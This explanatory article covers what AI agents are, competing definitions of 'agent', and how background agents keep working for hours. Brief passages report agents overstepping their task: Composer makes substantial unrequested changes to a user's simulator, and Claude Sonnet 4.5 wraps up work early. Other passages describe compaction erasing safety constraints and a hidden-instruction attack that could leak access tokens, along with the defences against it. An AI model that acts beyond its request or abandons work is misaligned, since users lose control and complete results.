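# AI agents as background workers: what separates them from chat assistants, and whether unattended work is the right measure

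## What separates an AI agent from a chat assistant?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in reply to text. A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something outside the conversation, for example by running code, searching the web or sending an email. A chat assistant answers one message at a time and leaves each next step to the user. If a user asks why a program crashes, a chat assistant explains what might be wrong and the user tries to fix it. An agent can open the program's files, run the program, read the error, change a line and run it again before replying.

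This definition follows Simon Willison's *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). Willison, a programmer who had earlier collected 211 definitions of the word from Twitter users, meant it for people who build the software. Other people often use "agent" to mean a replacement for an employee, or anything that works independently, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition among researchers either. Willison's definition is practical because anyone who can see how a system works inside can check whether it fits.

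### The agent loop

Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. In his example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, puts together a prompt. The prompt holds general instructions, a list of the tools with the inputs each one takes, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and finally the user's request.
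2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call. Here it produces a call for a command that prints the README.
3. The harness runs the command and adds both the call and its output to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which now has the text of the README to work from.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces a message without a tool call, in this case one announcing that the diagram is in place. Control then returns to the user.

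The model never runs anything itself. A tool call is text in a fixed format that gives a tool's name and the values to pass to it, and other code has to act on it. *How tool use works*, from Anthropic's developer documentation, describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the model chooses among them. The model receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but never the tool's code.

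Because of that division of labour, most of the limits on an agent are set in the harness. A harness can block a call, hold it until a person approves, or stop the loop after a set number of rounds. These limits may not cover every tool. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside suppliers, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

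A turn is everything between the user's request and the closing message. In a chat without tools, a turn is a single pass through the model. In Codex, a turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and its main output is often the changed files on disk, with the closing message as a notice that they are there. Each call lengthens the prompt, so long runs need a way to shorten it.

An agent's loop can end without the task being complete. In the version that Anthropic documents, the developer's program continues the loop as long as the model's response is labelled "tool use". Any other label ends it, whether the label marks a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal. None of these labels reflects a check of the work. An agent can end its turn with the same cheerful message whether it has drawn the right diagram or the wrong one, and some turns end with only a question to the user. Anthropic's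 *Building effective agents*, a guide by two of its engineers, calls it crucial that an agent get "ground truth" from its surroundings at each step, for instance by running the code it has just written. The guide also says that developers commonly set a maximum number of rounds so that a stuck agent eventually stops.

### One request, four ways

Suppose a retailer's sales report for October is about £40,000 higher than the accounts department expects, and the finance manager wants to know why. The import program caused the discrepancy by loading the Leeds shop's file twice, but nobody has found that out yet.

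She could paste the report into a chat assistant that has no tools. Within seconds it replies that the usual causes are duplicated rows, refunds that nobody subtracted, and sales from the first days of November. She checks the refunds first, because those went wrong in the spring, and finds nothing. When she tells the assistant, it suggests comparing the totals shop by shop. She does this in a spreadsheet and sees that the Leeds total looks wrong, and two messages later she has her answer. The suggestions were good, but she chose the order of the checks, did each one by hand, and still has to delete the extra rows from the database herself.

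The company might already have a workflow for this, which is a sequence of steps that a programmer fixes in advance, even if a model carries out some of them. On the first of every month, the workflow fetches each shop's total from the tills and from the report, subtracts one from the other, has a language model describe any differences in a readable paragraph, and emails the paragraph to the manager. She learns that Leeds is £40,000 too high, but not why, because the programmer never wrote a step that opens the import log. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability is useful, and agents for problems where nobody can list the steps beforehand. Comparing the totals in the Leeds report is a well-defined task, but finding the cause of a difference requires steps that nobody can list beforehand.

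With an agent, the manager types her request and follows the run on her screen. The model retrieves the report and then the till totals. When it finds the gap at Leeds, it checks the import log, a step no programmer specified for this case. The log lists the same file at 02:10 and again at 02:40. The model then issues a command to delete the second batch of rows, and the harness holds the command until the manager approves it or stops the run.

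A background agent works while the user does something else, and a request, a schedule or an event can start it. As a background agent, the same model with the same tools starts at six in the morning on the first of the month and makes much the same calls. At nine the manager opens a message that names the duplicated file. Depending on the harness, the agent may have already deleted the rows, or it may be waiting for her to approve the deletion. If it wrongly concluded at the second call that the tills were at fault, nobody saw it happen, and she has to work that out from the finished message.

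| | Who chooses the next step | What changes outside the conversation | Who or what starts the work | When a person first sees a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat exchange | The user | Nothing, until the user acts | The user | Seconds after each message |
| Fixed workflow | The programmer, in advance | Whatever the fixed steps write or send | A date | At the end of the run |
| Agent the user watches | The model, within the harness's limits | Anything the tools can write to | The user | During the run, call by call |
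| Background agent | The model, within the harness's limits | The same, or nothing if the tools only read | A schedule | Hours later, in a finished message |

### How the four differences come apart

A system can rank high in one column of the table and low in another, so the table doesn't give a single ranking from chat assistant to background agent.

The workflow starts automatically every month, but the model in it doesn't choose anything. Ordinary payroll software has run automatically for decades. An agent, by contrast, may choose dozens of steps in a row but still do nothing until someone asks. Fidji Simo made this point about the industry in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, where she presented OpenAI's plans as its head of applications: "most agents still need to be told what to do."

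An agent can also choose its own steps without changing anything. OpenAI's Dots, introduced in September 2026, are agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the research a Dot does on its own initiative uses read-only tools. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a Dot starts work without being asked but leaves the spending decisions to its user. It notices that the user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. After the user picks one, the Dot brings up the order and waits for approval before placing it.

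The loosest of the four distinctions is when a person first sees the result, because it can change while the agent's loop stays the same. If the finance manager goes to lunch while her agent is working, the watched agent becomes a background one.

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent operates without user involvement. In the sales example, the watched agent and the scheduled one run the same model with the same tools but differ in autonomy.

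Capability is how well a system performs tasks, regardless of how much human involvement its design requires. An agent that finds the duplicated file every time but has to ask before it deletes a row is quite capable but has little autonomy.

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, correct or supply something before the work can continue. The user who confirms the dinner order is in the loop, but someone who only watches the log is not, because the run would continue without them.

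### Chat products that run tools

A few years ago, users could tell a chat assistant from an agent by its interface, because a chat assistant was just a text box with no access to anything else. The text box remains, but the system behind it has changed. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced that ChatGPT could carry out tasks on its own computer. ChatGPT Work, which can spend hours on one assignment, followed a year later. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* (2026) describes it as an agent inside ChatGPT for jobs more complex than a typical chat request.

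Users no longer have to send a message to start the work, either. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains how to have ChatGPT run a task once or repeatedly, or watch for a change such as the delivery of a package. In *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*, Bonifacic (2026) reported that the upgraded tool reached free accounts in August 2026, and that paying users could have a prompt run whenever something happened in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. OpenAI warns that such a task may pause if a step needs approval, so it may still have to wait for the user.

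Even a single reply in an ordinary chat may involve a loop. Some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic explains that one request can trigger several searches there, with the model processing each batch of results and searching again before it returns a response. The user sees only one question and one answer, but the process fits this section's opening definition of an agent, if a small one, although few people would call it that.

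Vendors don't always distinguish agents from assistants consistently. Google Cloud's *What is an AI agent?* has a table that puts them in separate columns and calls agents proactive and assistants reactive. The text beside the table defines AI assistants as AI agents that work directly with users. Both descriptions are reasonable, but together they make the product label a poor guide. Someone about to use one of these systems will learn more from the four questions in the sales example, especially the one about what the system can change.

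### What users expect an agent to do

People bring their chat habits to agents, and there is some evidence of how those habits fail. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, which has since become part of ChatGPT agent. Most participants used chatbots every day or several times a week, but none had used an agent. Each had an hour and attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. They thought aloud as they worked, and an interviewer questioned them afterwards.

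Participants generally managed the tasks and liked the products. Average scores on a standard 100-point usability questionnaire ranged from about 70 to 91, depending on the task and the agent. However, Shome and colleagues had chosen tasks they knew were doable, and they acknowledge that novelty may have raised the scores. The results on what participants thought was happening are more revealing.

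Many participants did not know how much the agent would do once they pressed enter, and they hesitated because a prompt might set off a lot of unnecessary work. The researchers call this hesitation "prompt gambling." Some tried to limit the risk by giving only the first step of the task, as they might in a chat, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote long, careful opening instructions because they believed the result depended entirely on them. A few were surprised by how much the agent could do without their help. One participant expected to have to supply source material for the slides, but the agent did the research itself.

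The clearest misunderstanding involved the "Take Over" button, which let users of both products temporarily control the agent's computer. While making slides, Operator repeatedly asked people to take over, sign in to Google Slides, and hand control back. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," one of them complained. In a chat, users know when it is their turn because they always have the next move. An agent hands work back partway through for a narrow purpose, and these users could not tell what it was. Better interfaces can make such requests clearer but won't eliminate them, because some steps are left to the user by design. A Dot, for example, leaves password changes to its owner.

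People also missed cases where the agent needed help but did not ask for it. Fourteen of the 31 met at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without showing an error message. Many users did not notice the failure, and some who did blamed their own computer or their own ignorance. Others asked for a pause or stop button in case the agent went off course.

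Shome and colleagues attribute the pattern to vague instructions having more serious consequences with agents. A poor prompt to a chatbot may require another message, but the same prompt to an agent can launch a long series of actions, some of them irreversible, before the user notices the misunderstanding. This explanation is plausible and fits how the agent loop works, but the researchers could not test it because they had no group doing the same tasks with a plain chatbot. They acknowledge this and do not claim that chatbots are free of these problems. Their script may also have added to the confusion, since the interviewer introduced each agent as a tool for talking to an AI assistant, "similar to ChatGPT". Lassiter and Bent cite the study as a sign that loose definitions of "agent" distort what users expect. That goes further than the data, because the researchers did not vary the definition,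 and much of the trouble came from buttons and missing error messages.

Some of the participants' problems were specific to two products from 2025, and later versions may well freeze less often or give better explanations. The sessions were also a mild test, because every participant sat in front of the screen for the full twenty minutes of each task while an interviewer occasionally asked what they thought was happening. Someone who schedules the same agent for six in the morning won't be watching the screen or answering questions about it, and may not learn until nine that the browser froze.

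## Why do definitions of "agent" disagree, and which of them require autonomy?

Willison's "tools in a loop" definition doesn't depend on how long the loop runs or whether anyone watches it. OpenAI's definition, which Lassiter and Bent quote, is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf." If a programmer approves each command before her coding tool runs it, the tool is an agent by Willison's definition, but whether it is one by OpenAI's depends on how much help "independently" allows.

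People disagreed about the word "agent" long before language models could use tools, partly because of how it is used in ordinary English. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about ten definitions then in circulation and traced them to two everyday uses. An agent can be anything that acts, or someone who acts for another person with permission, as an estate agent does. IBM's definition at the time followed the second sense, describing software that carries out operations "on behalf of a user or another program with some degree of independence." OpenAI's wording is very similar. Franklin and Graesser also suspected that each author had written a definition to fit a favourite set of examples.

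The adjective "agentic" has a separate history. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) traces it to social psychology, especially a 1986 book by Albert Bandura, who used it for people's capacity to direct their own actions. The word therefore implied independence before anyone applied it to software. Inria (2026), the French computer science institute, found "a level of autonomy to achieve a goal" in every definition of agentic AI that it reviewed.

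### Definitions from the 1990s

The broadest definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They count as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors (parts that change something, such as a motor). Franklin and Graesser point out that every program qualifies if the environment is whatever supplies its input and takes its output. That result fits Russell and Norvig's purpose, since they meant the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and not as a way to sort the world into agents and everything else.

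Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, credits Russell and Norvig's textbook with a stricter definition, in which an agent operates autonomously, perceives its environment, persists over a prolonged period, adapts to change, and creates and pursues goals. People who cite the textbook for this definition will disagree with those who cite it for the short one about whether autonomy is necessary.

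Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, separated a weak notion of agency, which they thought fairly uncontentious, from a stronger one. Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

- **Autonomy:** it operates "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people, in some kind of agent-communication language.
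- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds in good time when something changes.
- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuing goals, as well as responding to events.

The stronger notion keeps all four requirements, but researchers who use it also design or describe the system in terms people normally apply to each other: knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. This addition can only reduce the number of systems that count as agents, and the stronger notion still requires autonomy.

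Autonomy in this paper has little to do with hours of unattended work. In one of its imagined scenes, a user is editing a file when her digital assistant tells her that a conference has accepted her paper. The assistant looks into travel arrangements without being told to, and a short time later it shows her the cheapest and most convenient options. She is at the computer throughout and presumably still chooses how to travel, but the assistant shows autonomy and initiative because it started the search itself.

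Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. Their autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in ways that affect what it senses later. They admit that a thermostat qualifies, because it switches on the heating and later senses a warmer room. A payroll program doesn't qualify, both because its output doesn't normally affect its later input and because after one run it "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again." A spell checker that a user runs on a finished document is typically just a program, but one that corrects mistakes as the user types might well be an agent.

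This definition emphasizes time more than most do. It also fits the modern agent loop well, since Franklin and Graesser's software agent, once started, "typically runs until it decides not to." They conceded that a class containing both thermostats and people was too large to be very useful, and suggested narrowing it by adding properties such as learning or the ability to move between machines.

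### Did the older definitions require autonomy?

Lassiter and Bent's September 2026 survey is wrong about the field when it says that autonomous rational action, which it explains as the independent pursuit of goals, is historically not a criterion for agenthood. The first property on Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 list includes freedom from direct human intervention, and they present the list as perhaps the most general way in which people use the term "agent". Bent's own 2025 paper reports the view in Weiss's 1999 textbook that the centrality of autonomy was the only point of general agreement.

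Lassiter and Bent cite Wooldridge's 1992 doctoral thesis for the claim, but they probably have in mind an argument from Wooldridge and Jennings's earlier survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*. Wooldridge and Jennings define autonomy as operating without direct intervention or guidance, and they call autonomous rational action "a weak criterion for agenthood" because even a transistor, a simple electronic switch, meets it. That is a good reason to think autonomy isn't enough to make something an agent, but it has no bearing on whether an agent needs autonomy.

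The earlier survey does give Lassiter and Bent some support. In it, Wooldridge and Jennings abandon definitions based on action and instead define an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description treats it as having attitudes such as beliefs and desires. One could say that a light switch passes current because it believes we want it to, but the switch is easily explained without that belief. For a complicated program, a description in terms of beliefs may be the only practical one. This definition includes no condition about human intervention. So autonomy was not the criterion in one strand of thinking, but the same two researchers put it first on their list in 1995.

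### Definitions for language models

Newer definitions are usually based on what the model does inside the system. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* defines agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and control how they accomplish a task. This definition excludes workflows, but a person can still be closely involved. The agents the guide describes work independently once the task is clear and may pause for feedback at checkpoints or when they get stuck.

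Willison reached his definition after years of avoiding the word. He had collected 211 definitions, which Google's Gemini model sorted into 13 groups at his request. He decided against requiring that a user set the goal, because some agents get their goals from another model. He also saw no need to require memory, since the growing prompt already serves as short-term memory. The phrase "to achieve a goal" in his definition implies a stopping condition, so an agent in his sense works in a bounded loop.

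In some definitions, the word "autonomous" excludes nothing. The French company Mistral introduced its agents in May 2025 as "autonomous systems powered by large language models" that can plan, use tools and take actions. In his running collection, *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, Willison translates this as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) plus a bundle of tools running in a loop. The collection also includes two Anthropic definitions from within a month of each other. An employee told a workshop that agents are "models using tools in a loop", and an engineering article added "autonomously." It is hard to think of a system that would meet only one of them.

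Independence seems to matter more in OpenAI's definition. When the company released Operator in January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said of agents: "You give them a task and they go off and do it." But Operator, which OpenAI called its first agent, often stopped to ask for confirmation or hand control to the user. Either "independently" allows for such interruptions, or Operator did not fully meet OpenAI's definition.

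In business, "agent" often means a replacement for a member of staff, as in "customer support agent" or "sales agent." Willison likes this sense least, partly because a program can't be held accountable as an employee can. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a version of it in October 2025, when he told an interviewer to think of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern." He predicted that agents in this sense would need about a decade to work properly. The day before, Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents. Both men knew the same coding products, and Willison attributed the gap largely to the definition, since agents in his sense, software that runs tools in a loop, had already arrived. Some of the disagreement was about quality, because Karpathy had found coding agents unhelpful on an unusual project of his own.

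Official bodies have been slower to commit to a definition. In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a survey of existing definitions that identifies their most common features and maps them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, counts about ten proposed definitions in that survey (*Agentic AI*, 2026). The OECD's summary, *What agentic AI is and does*, distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI", so a finding about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

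The OECD's definition of an AI system allows for varying levels of autonomy but sets no minimum. NIST, the US standards institute, adapted that definition for its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and also set no minimum. NIST's version likewise covers AI systems in general and has no separate test for agents. The OECD's scale for grading autonomy starts with systems that only make recommendations.

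### Bent's graded definition

Bent tries to settle the disagreement by asking first whether a system is an agent and then how agentic it is. To count as an agent, a system must meet three requirements, and autonomy isn't one of them. It must change its environment in a lasting and observable way, pursue goals through several steps that it adapts to circumstances, and keep a record of the state of its environment that persists between interactions. Bent then grades systems that meet all three requirements on five dimensions of what she calls agenticness, the degree to which a system has the characteristics people associate with agents. Each dimension has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level.

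- **Environmental interaction** ranges from a robotic arm that picks up parts at known positions to a household robot that can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- **Goal-directed behaviour** starts with one goal and simple adjustments, such as reorganising part of a warehouse when stock changes. At the advanced level, a system forms abstract goals of its own.
- **Temporal coherence** is consistency over time. A smart home that remembers recent temperature settings has a little of it, and a research system that can connect today's result to an experiment from months ago has a lot.
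- **Learning and adaptation** covers improvement with experience, from occasional retraining to continuous learning.
- **Autonomy** is the ability to operate without constant guidance, including when something goes wrong. A trading program that falls back on preset rules is at the threshold level, and a factory controller that works out a new response to an unfamiliar breakdown is advanced.

The grades make some disputes unnecessary. One of Bent's examples is an assistant that manages a calendar, books travel and makes phone calls, but asks its user to confirm significant decisions. Bent gives it an intermediate grade for autonomy, whereas under a yes-or-no definition that requires independence, people could argue about whether the confirmations disqualify it. A robot vacuum cleaner gets the same autonomy grade but lower ones for environmental interaction and goals, which seems a fair description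 of both.

Temporal coherence is also different from run time, though the term "long-running" tends to combine the two. An agent that works for eight hours but loses track of its instructions in the second hour has a long run time but little coherence.

The minimum requirements are still yes-or-no, though, so people can argue about those instead. Bent calls language models with tools a significant edge case that depends on the details of each system. She also isn't entirely consistent about the requirements. She excludes older expert systems, which apply fixed rules to questions in one field, partly because they don't learn, although learning is one of the graded dimensions rather than a minimum requirement.

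The autonomy scale's lowest level already involves some independent operation, so a system that asks before every step has no obvious place on the scale. The scale also combines freedom from guidance with skill at handling errors, so a single grade can't show autonomy and capability separately. Bent describes her ratings as illustrative and calls for quantitative measures. Until those exist, two careful people could grade the same assistant differently, and the framework doesn't specify how to rank two systems when each is ahead on different dimensions.

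A graded definition can also include low supervision. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI defined agenticness as the degree to which a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments "with limited direct supervision." On their scale, working with less supervision is part of what makes a system more agentic. Bent grades supervision separately, so a reader can ignore it.

### Five systems put to the test

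The definitions are easier to compare on particular machines:

1. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm.
2. A scheduled script copies the day's new files to a backup disk at two in the morning and stops.
3. A chatbot with web search receives a question, decides whether to search, reads the results, searches again if necessary and answers.
4. A supervised coding agent fixes a bug while a programmer approves each command.
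5. An overnight coding agent has the same model, the same tools and the same bug, but it received its permissions in advance and the programmer sees the result in the morning.

| Definition | Requires low supervision? | Thermostat | Scheduled script | Chatbot with web search | Supervised coding agent | Overnight coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig's short definition | No | Yes | Yes, read broadly | Yes, read broadly | Yes | Yes |
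| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | Partly | Yes | No | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| Willison | No | No | No | Yes, if it can search repeatedly | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's guide | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Replacement for staff | Yes | No | No | No | No | Only if it takes over a job |
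| Bent's entry requirements | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

Franklin and Graesser themselves classed the thermostat as an agent, and the backup script fails their definition for the same reasons as their payroll program. Most of the other entries are interpretations of the definitions' wording, and some are debatable. The chatbot probably fails Bent's requirements because a search has no lasting effect. It probably fails Franklin and Graesser's because their agent must work without anyone feeding it input, and a chatbot needs a question. The OpenAI row assumes that "systems" means AI systems, as it does in Altman's version. Without that assumption, the backup script would qualify more clearly than the supervised coding agent, since it does a task on someone's behalf every night without asking questions.

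The two coding agents differ only in supervision, so they show most clearly which definitions depend on it. Russell and Norvig's short definition, Willison's, Anthropic's and Bent's treat them alike. Under Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion, the programmer's approvals look like direct intervention, although one could argue that the agent still chooses every command she approves. The same dispute arises under OpenAI's definition. The business sense is the strictest, because a programmer who spends all afternoon approving commands hasn't been replaced.

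None of the definitions in the table sets a minimum run time. Franklin and Graesser require action over time, but a coding agent that fixes a bug in two minutes can meet that condition if each change affects what it reads next. Persistence, which is on the longer list that Bent attributes to Russell and Norvig, comes closest to requiring an agent to run for a long time. Three researchers at Apple also required it in 1994, to distinguish agents from subroutines, which are pieces of code that a larger program calls as needed. But a system can persist without working on anything for long, like a thermostat that runs for twenty years and takes only a moment to make each decision.

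### What depends on the choice

In research, the definition determines which systems people compare. Bent contrasts two 2024 papers from the same conference that both centre on agents. Kim and colleagues linked several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while Zhang and colleagues trained agents by trial and error to play hide-and-seek and find treasure. A test designed for one would be useless for the other. Lassiter and Bent point out that even among systems built on language models, "agent" can refer to one that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective over many steps or one that changes its behaviour with experience, and each needs a different evaluation.

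Studies that measure autonomy have a particular reason to leave it out of their definition of an agent. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic counted AI systems in its customers' data as agents if they had tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents, and it scored autonomy separately from 1 to 10. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a human in the loop in some way. If Anthropic had counted only systems that work without people, it would have excluded most of the sample, and the remaining agents would have looked very independent.

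The word "agent" can also confuse buyers. A manager who hears "sales agent" may expect something that does a salesperson's job, while the developer who supplies it may be using the word as PydanticAI does. In that programming framework, an agent is a container for a system prompt, some tools and an optional format for the result. Both uses are correct in their own trades. Counting agents doesn't clarify much either. In a May 2026 remark that Willison collected, Boris Mann compared having "11 AI agents" to having 11 spreadsheets or 11 browser tabs. CNIL adds that "conversational agent" was already an established term, so a product sold under that name may be an ordinary chat assistant.

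A regulator's definition of "agent" determines who has to comply. Suppose a rule covers only systems that act without human approval. If the retailer's agent that found the duplicated sales file deletes the extra rows by itself, the rule applies. If the company adds an approval button, the agent falls outside the rule, even if the employee who presses the button never reads the request. The agent has the same access to the database in both cases. A rule for any AI system with tools would close that gap, but it would also cover a chatbot that can only search the web.

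Official texts don't all define "agent" on the same basis. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares definitions in documents from bodies including the OECD, NIST, the UK's data protection regulator, Singapore, New Zealand and New South Wales, and tests them for technical accuracy. Some policy writers have returned to the older sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does. The advocate Richard Whitt proposed a measure called "agentiality", the degree to which a system has actual authority to represent its user, and Bent notes that people in public policy have already cited it. A system's authority can be unrelated to how closely it is supervised. An assistant might have permission to sign contracts for its user and still need her approval for each one, while a script that runs unwatched for years may have no authority to agree to anything.

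## How does an agent keep working in the background for hours or days?

An agent that works all night runs the same loop as one that works for two minutes, and the difficulty is keeping that loop going. Over several hours, the conversation can grow too long for the model to read, a machine can restart, a command can need permission from someone who is asleep, or the model can wrongly mark the task as finished. Software for background work mostly deals with problems like these. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, estimates that a programmer can build a working version in an evening with a short script and a data file. He thinks Google and Anthropic have mainly made that pattern recoverable, secure and observable.

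Suppose the retailer whose October report counted the Leeds file twice has 40 shops. Each shop has its own import script, because different people wrote them over the years. A programmer wants to replace all 40 with one shared module that refuses to load the same file twice. She expects the work to take her a week, so at six in the evening she gives it to a coding agent.

### The trigger

The programmer starts her job by typing a request, but a job can also start with nobody present. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, a saved task can start on a schedule, when another program calls it, or when something happens in a project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. One example in Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* runs at two every morning. It takes the top bug from the team's list, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request, a set of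 proposed changes for someone to review.

Codex can also wake up periodically. OpenAI's *Automations* distinguishes standalone automations, which start a new conversation each time, from thread automations, which return to an existing one. A standalone automation suits a nightly check for new bugs, while a thread automation is better for waiting on a slow command, because the agent still has the record of why it ran the command.

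Anthropic notes that a scheduled task on the user's own machine runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake, whereas a cloud task doesn't need the user's computer.

An unattended agent also needs rules for what it may treat as an instruction. In Claude Code's cloud tasks, Anthropic has the agent treat the saved prompt as its assignment but not as approval for actions during the run. Text that arrives with the trigger, such as an error report from a monitoring system, is labeled as untrusted data. Otherwise, anyone who obtained the task's access token could give the agent instructions.

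### An isolated workspace

The agent should not work in files the programmer may be editing. Claude Code's cloud tasks clone the project at the start of every run and normally put their changes on a separate branch, a parallel version that doesn't affect the main one. On the user's computer, Codex can use a worktree, a second working copy of the project. If the agent breaks the Leeds script at midnight, the version that runs in the morning is unaffected.

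The copy protects only code. When a user creates a cloud task in Claude Code, all of her connected services are included by default, and the agent can write to them under her name. It could send an embarrassing Slack message, for example, even if its code changes are isolated on a branch. She has to remove the services the agent doesn't need.

Access credentials need separate protection. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which the agent's code ran in the same container, an isolated software environment, as its access tokens. A malicious instruction hidden in something the agent read could have exposed the tokens just by getting the model to look around its own environment. Anthropic then moved the tokens out of the agent's reach. The system now sets up access to the code repository when it clones the repository, so the agent can save changes there without handling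 the token.

### The plan and the definition of "done"

Before a long run, agents in Cursor, a code editor, propose a plan and wait for approval. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* explains that a slightly wrong assumption can grow into a completely wrong solution when nobody is there to correct it. In the retailer's case, the agent proposes deleting each old script as soon as its replacement works, and the programmer asks it to keep them all until the end of the month.

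She also has to define "done". Codex and Claude Code both have a goal command that keeps the agent working, turn after turn, towards a stated outcome. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends that a goal specify the outcome, the evidence that would prove it, what must not get worse, which files and tools the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should give up. "Make this better" is a poor goal because nothing in the project could show that the agent had met it.

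The programmer writes that, for every shop, the new module must produce the same rows from October's files as the old script did, apart from duplicates. Loading any file a second time must change nothing. The agent must not touch the live database, and if it can't convert a shop, it should leave the old script in place and report why.

Agents can work out some of these details themselves. In an Anthropic experiment on building whole applications, a planning agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Before each stage, a building agent and an evaluating agent agreed on what would count as finished. One stage, a level editor for a game-making app, had 27 criteria. Anthropic had the planner leave out fine technical detail because an early mistake there would spread through everything built on it.

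### Summarising when the context fills

By nine in the evening, the agent has read most of the scripts and run hundreds of commands. The conversation is nearing the limit of the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and the harness continues with the summary in place of the older text. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex does this automatically and can do it repeatedly during one task.

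In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe how Cursor's own model, Composer, keeps working on long tasks. When the text reaches a fixed length, the harness inserts a request for a summary. Composer chooses what to keep and writes the summary, and the harness adds the state of the plan and the remaining tasks. On one problem, making the game Doom run on a simulated processor, Composer worked for 170 rounds and reduced more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 1,000. A person checking the run could learn a lot from the summary, which listed the goal, the files written, the errors fixed and what was still broken. It also recorded substantial changes to the simulator the user had supplied, which the user's request hadn't mentioned.

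When a model summarizes its work, it must decide what to drop before it knows what it will need. A summary written at nine could easily omit the rule about the live database, which may not matter until four in the morning. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, cites research showing that compaction can erase safety constraints in this way. Harnesses can reduce the risk by storing the goal separately and reinserting it, as Codex is designed to do, but this doesn't always work. *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a known fault in which Codex could lose the prompts that restate the goal after compaction, and then lose track of the goal.

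Another approach is to discard the conversation and start a fresh agent with a written handover. Anthropic needed this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early when it estimated that it was near its context limit. Summarising the conversation didn't stop this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. Starting a fresh agent did, but it used extra time and tokens, and the handover had to contain everything the next agent needed.

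### Notes, checkpoints and retries

Files can hold details that a summary might lose. In an earlier Anthropic harness, an initialising agent turned a broad request into lasting files, including a feature list, according to an account of a 2026 conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026). Each later session worked on one feature and left notes for the next. The retailer's agent keeps a similar list of the 40 shops, with a status and a comment for each.

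Notes can preserve mistakes too. At eight o'clock the agent writes that all 40 shops write dates with the day before the month, which is true of the 12 it has checked. Unless something makes the agent recheck the evidence, it may rely on that note for the other 28 in later sessions.

After each shop passes its tests, the agent commits its changes, saving a version it can return to if the next conversion goes badly. A commit doesn't save the conversation, so Anthropic's managed service keeps a session log, a record of everything that has happened, outside both the container and the harness. If a container fails, the harness reports the failure to the model as a failed tool call, and the model can request a new container. If the harness itself crashes, a replacement reads the log and resumes from the last event. The agent can also look up details in the log that a summary left out.

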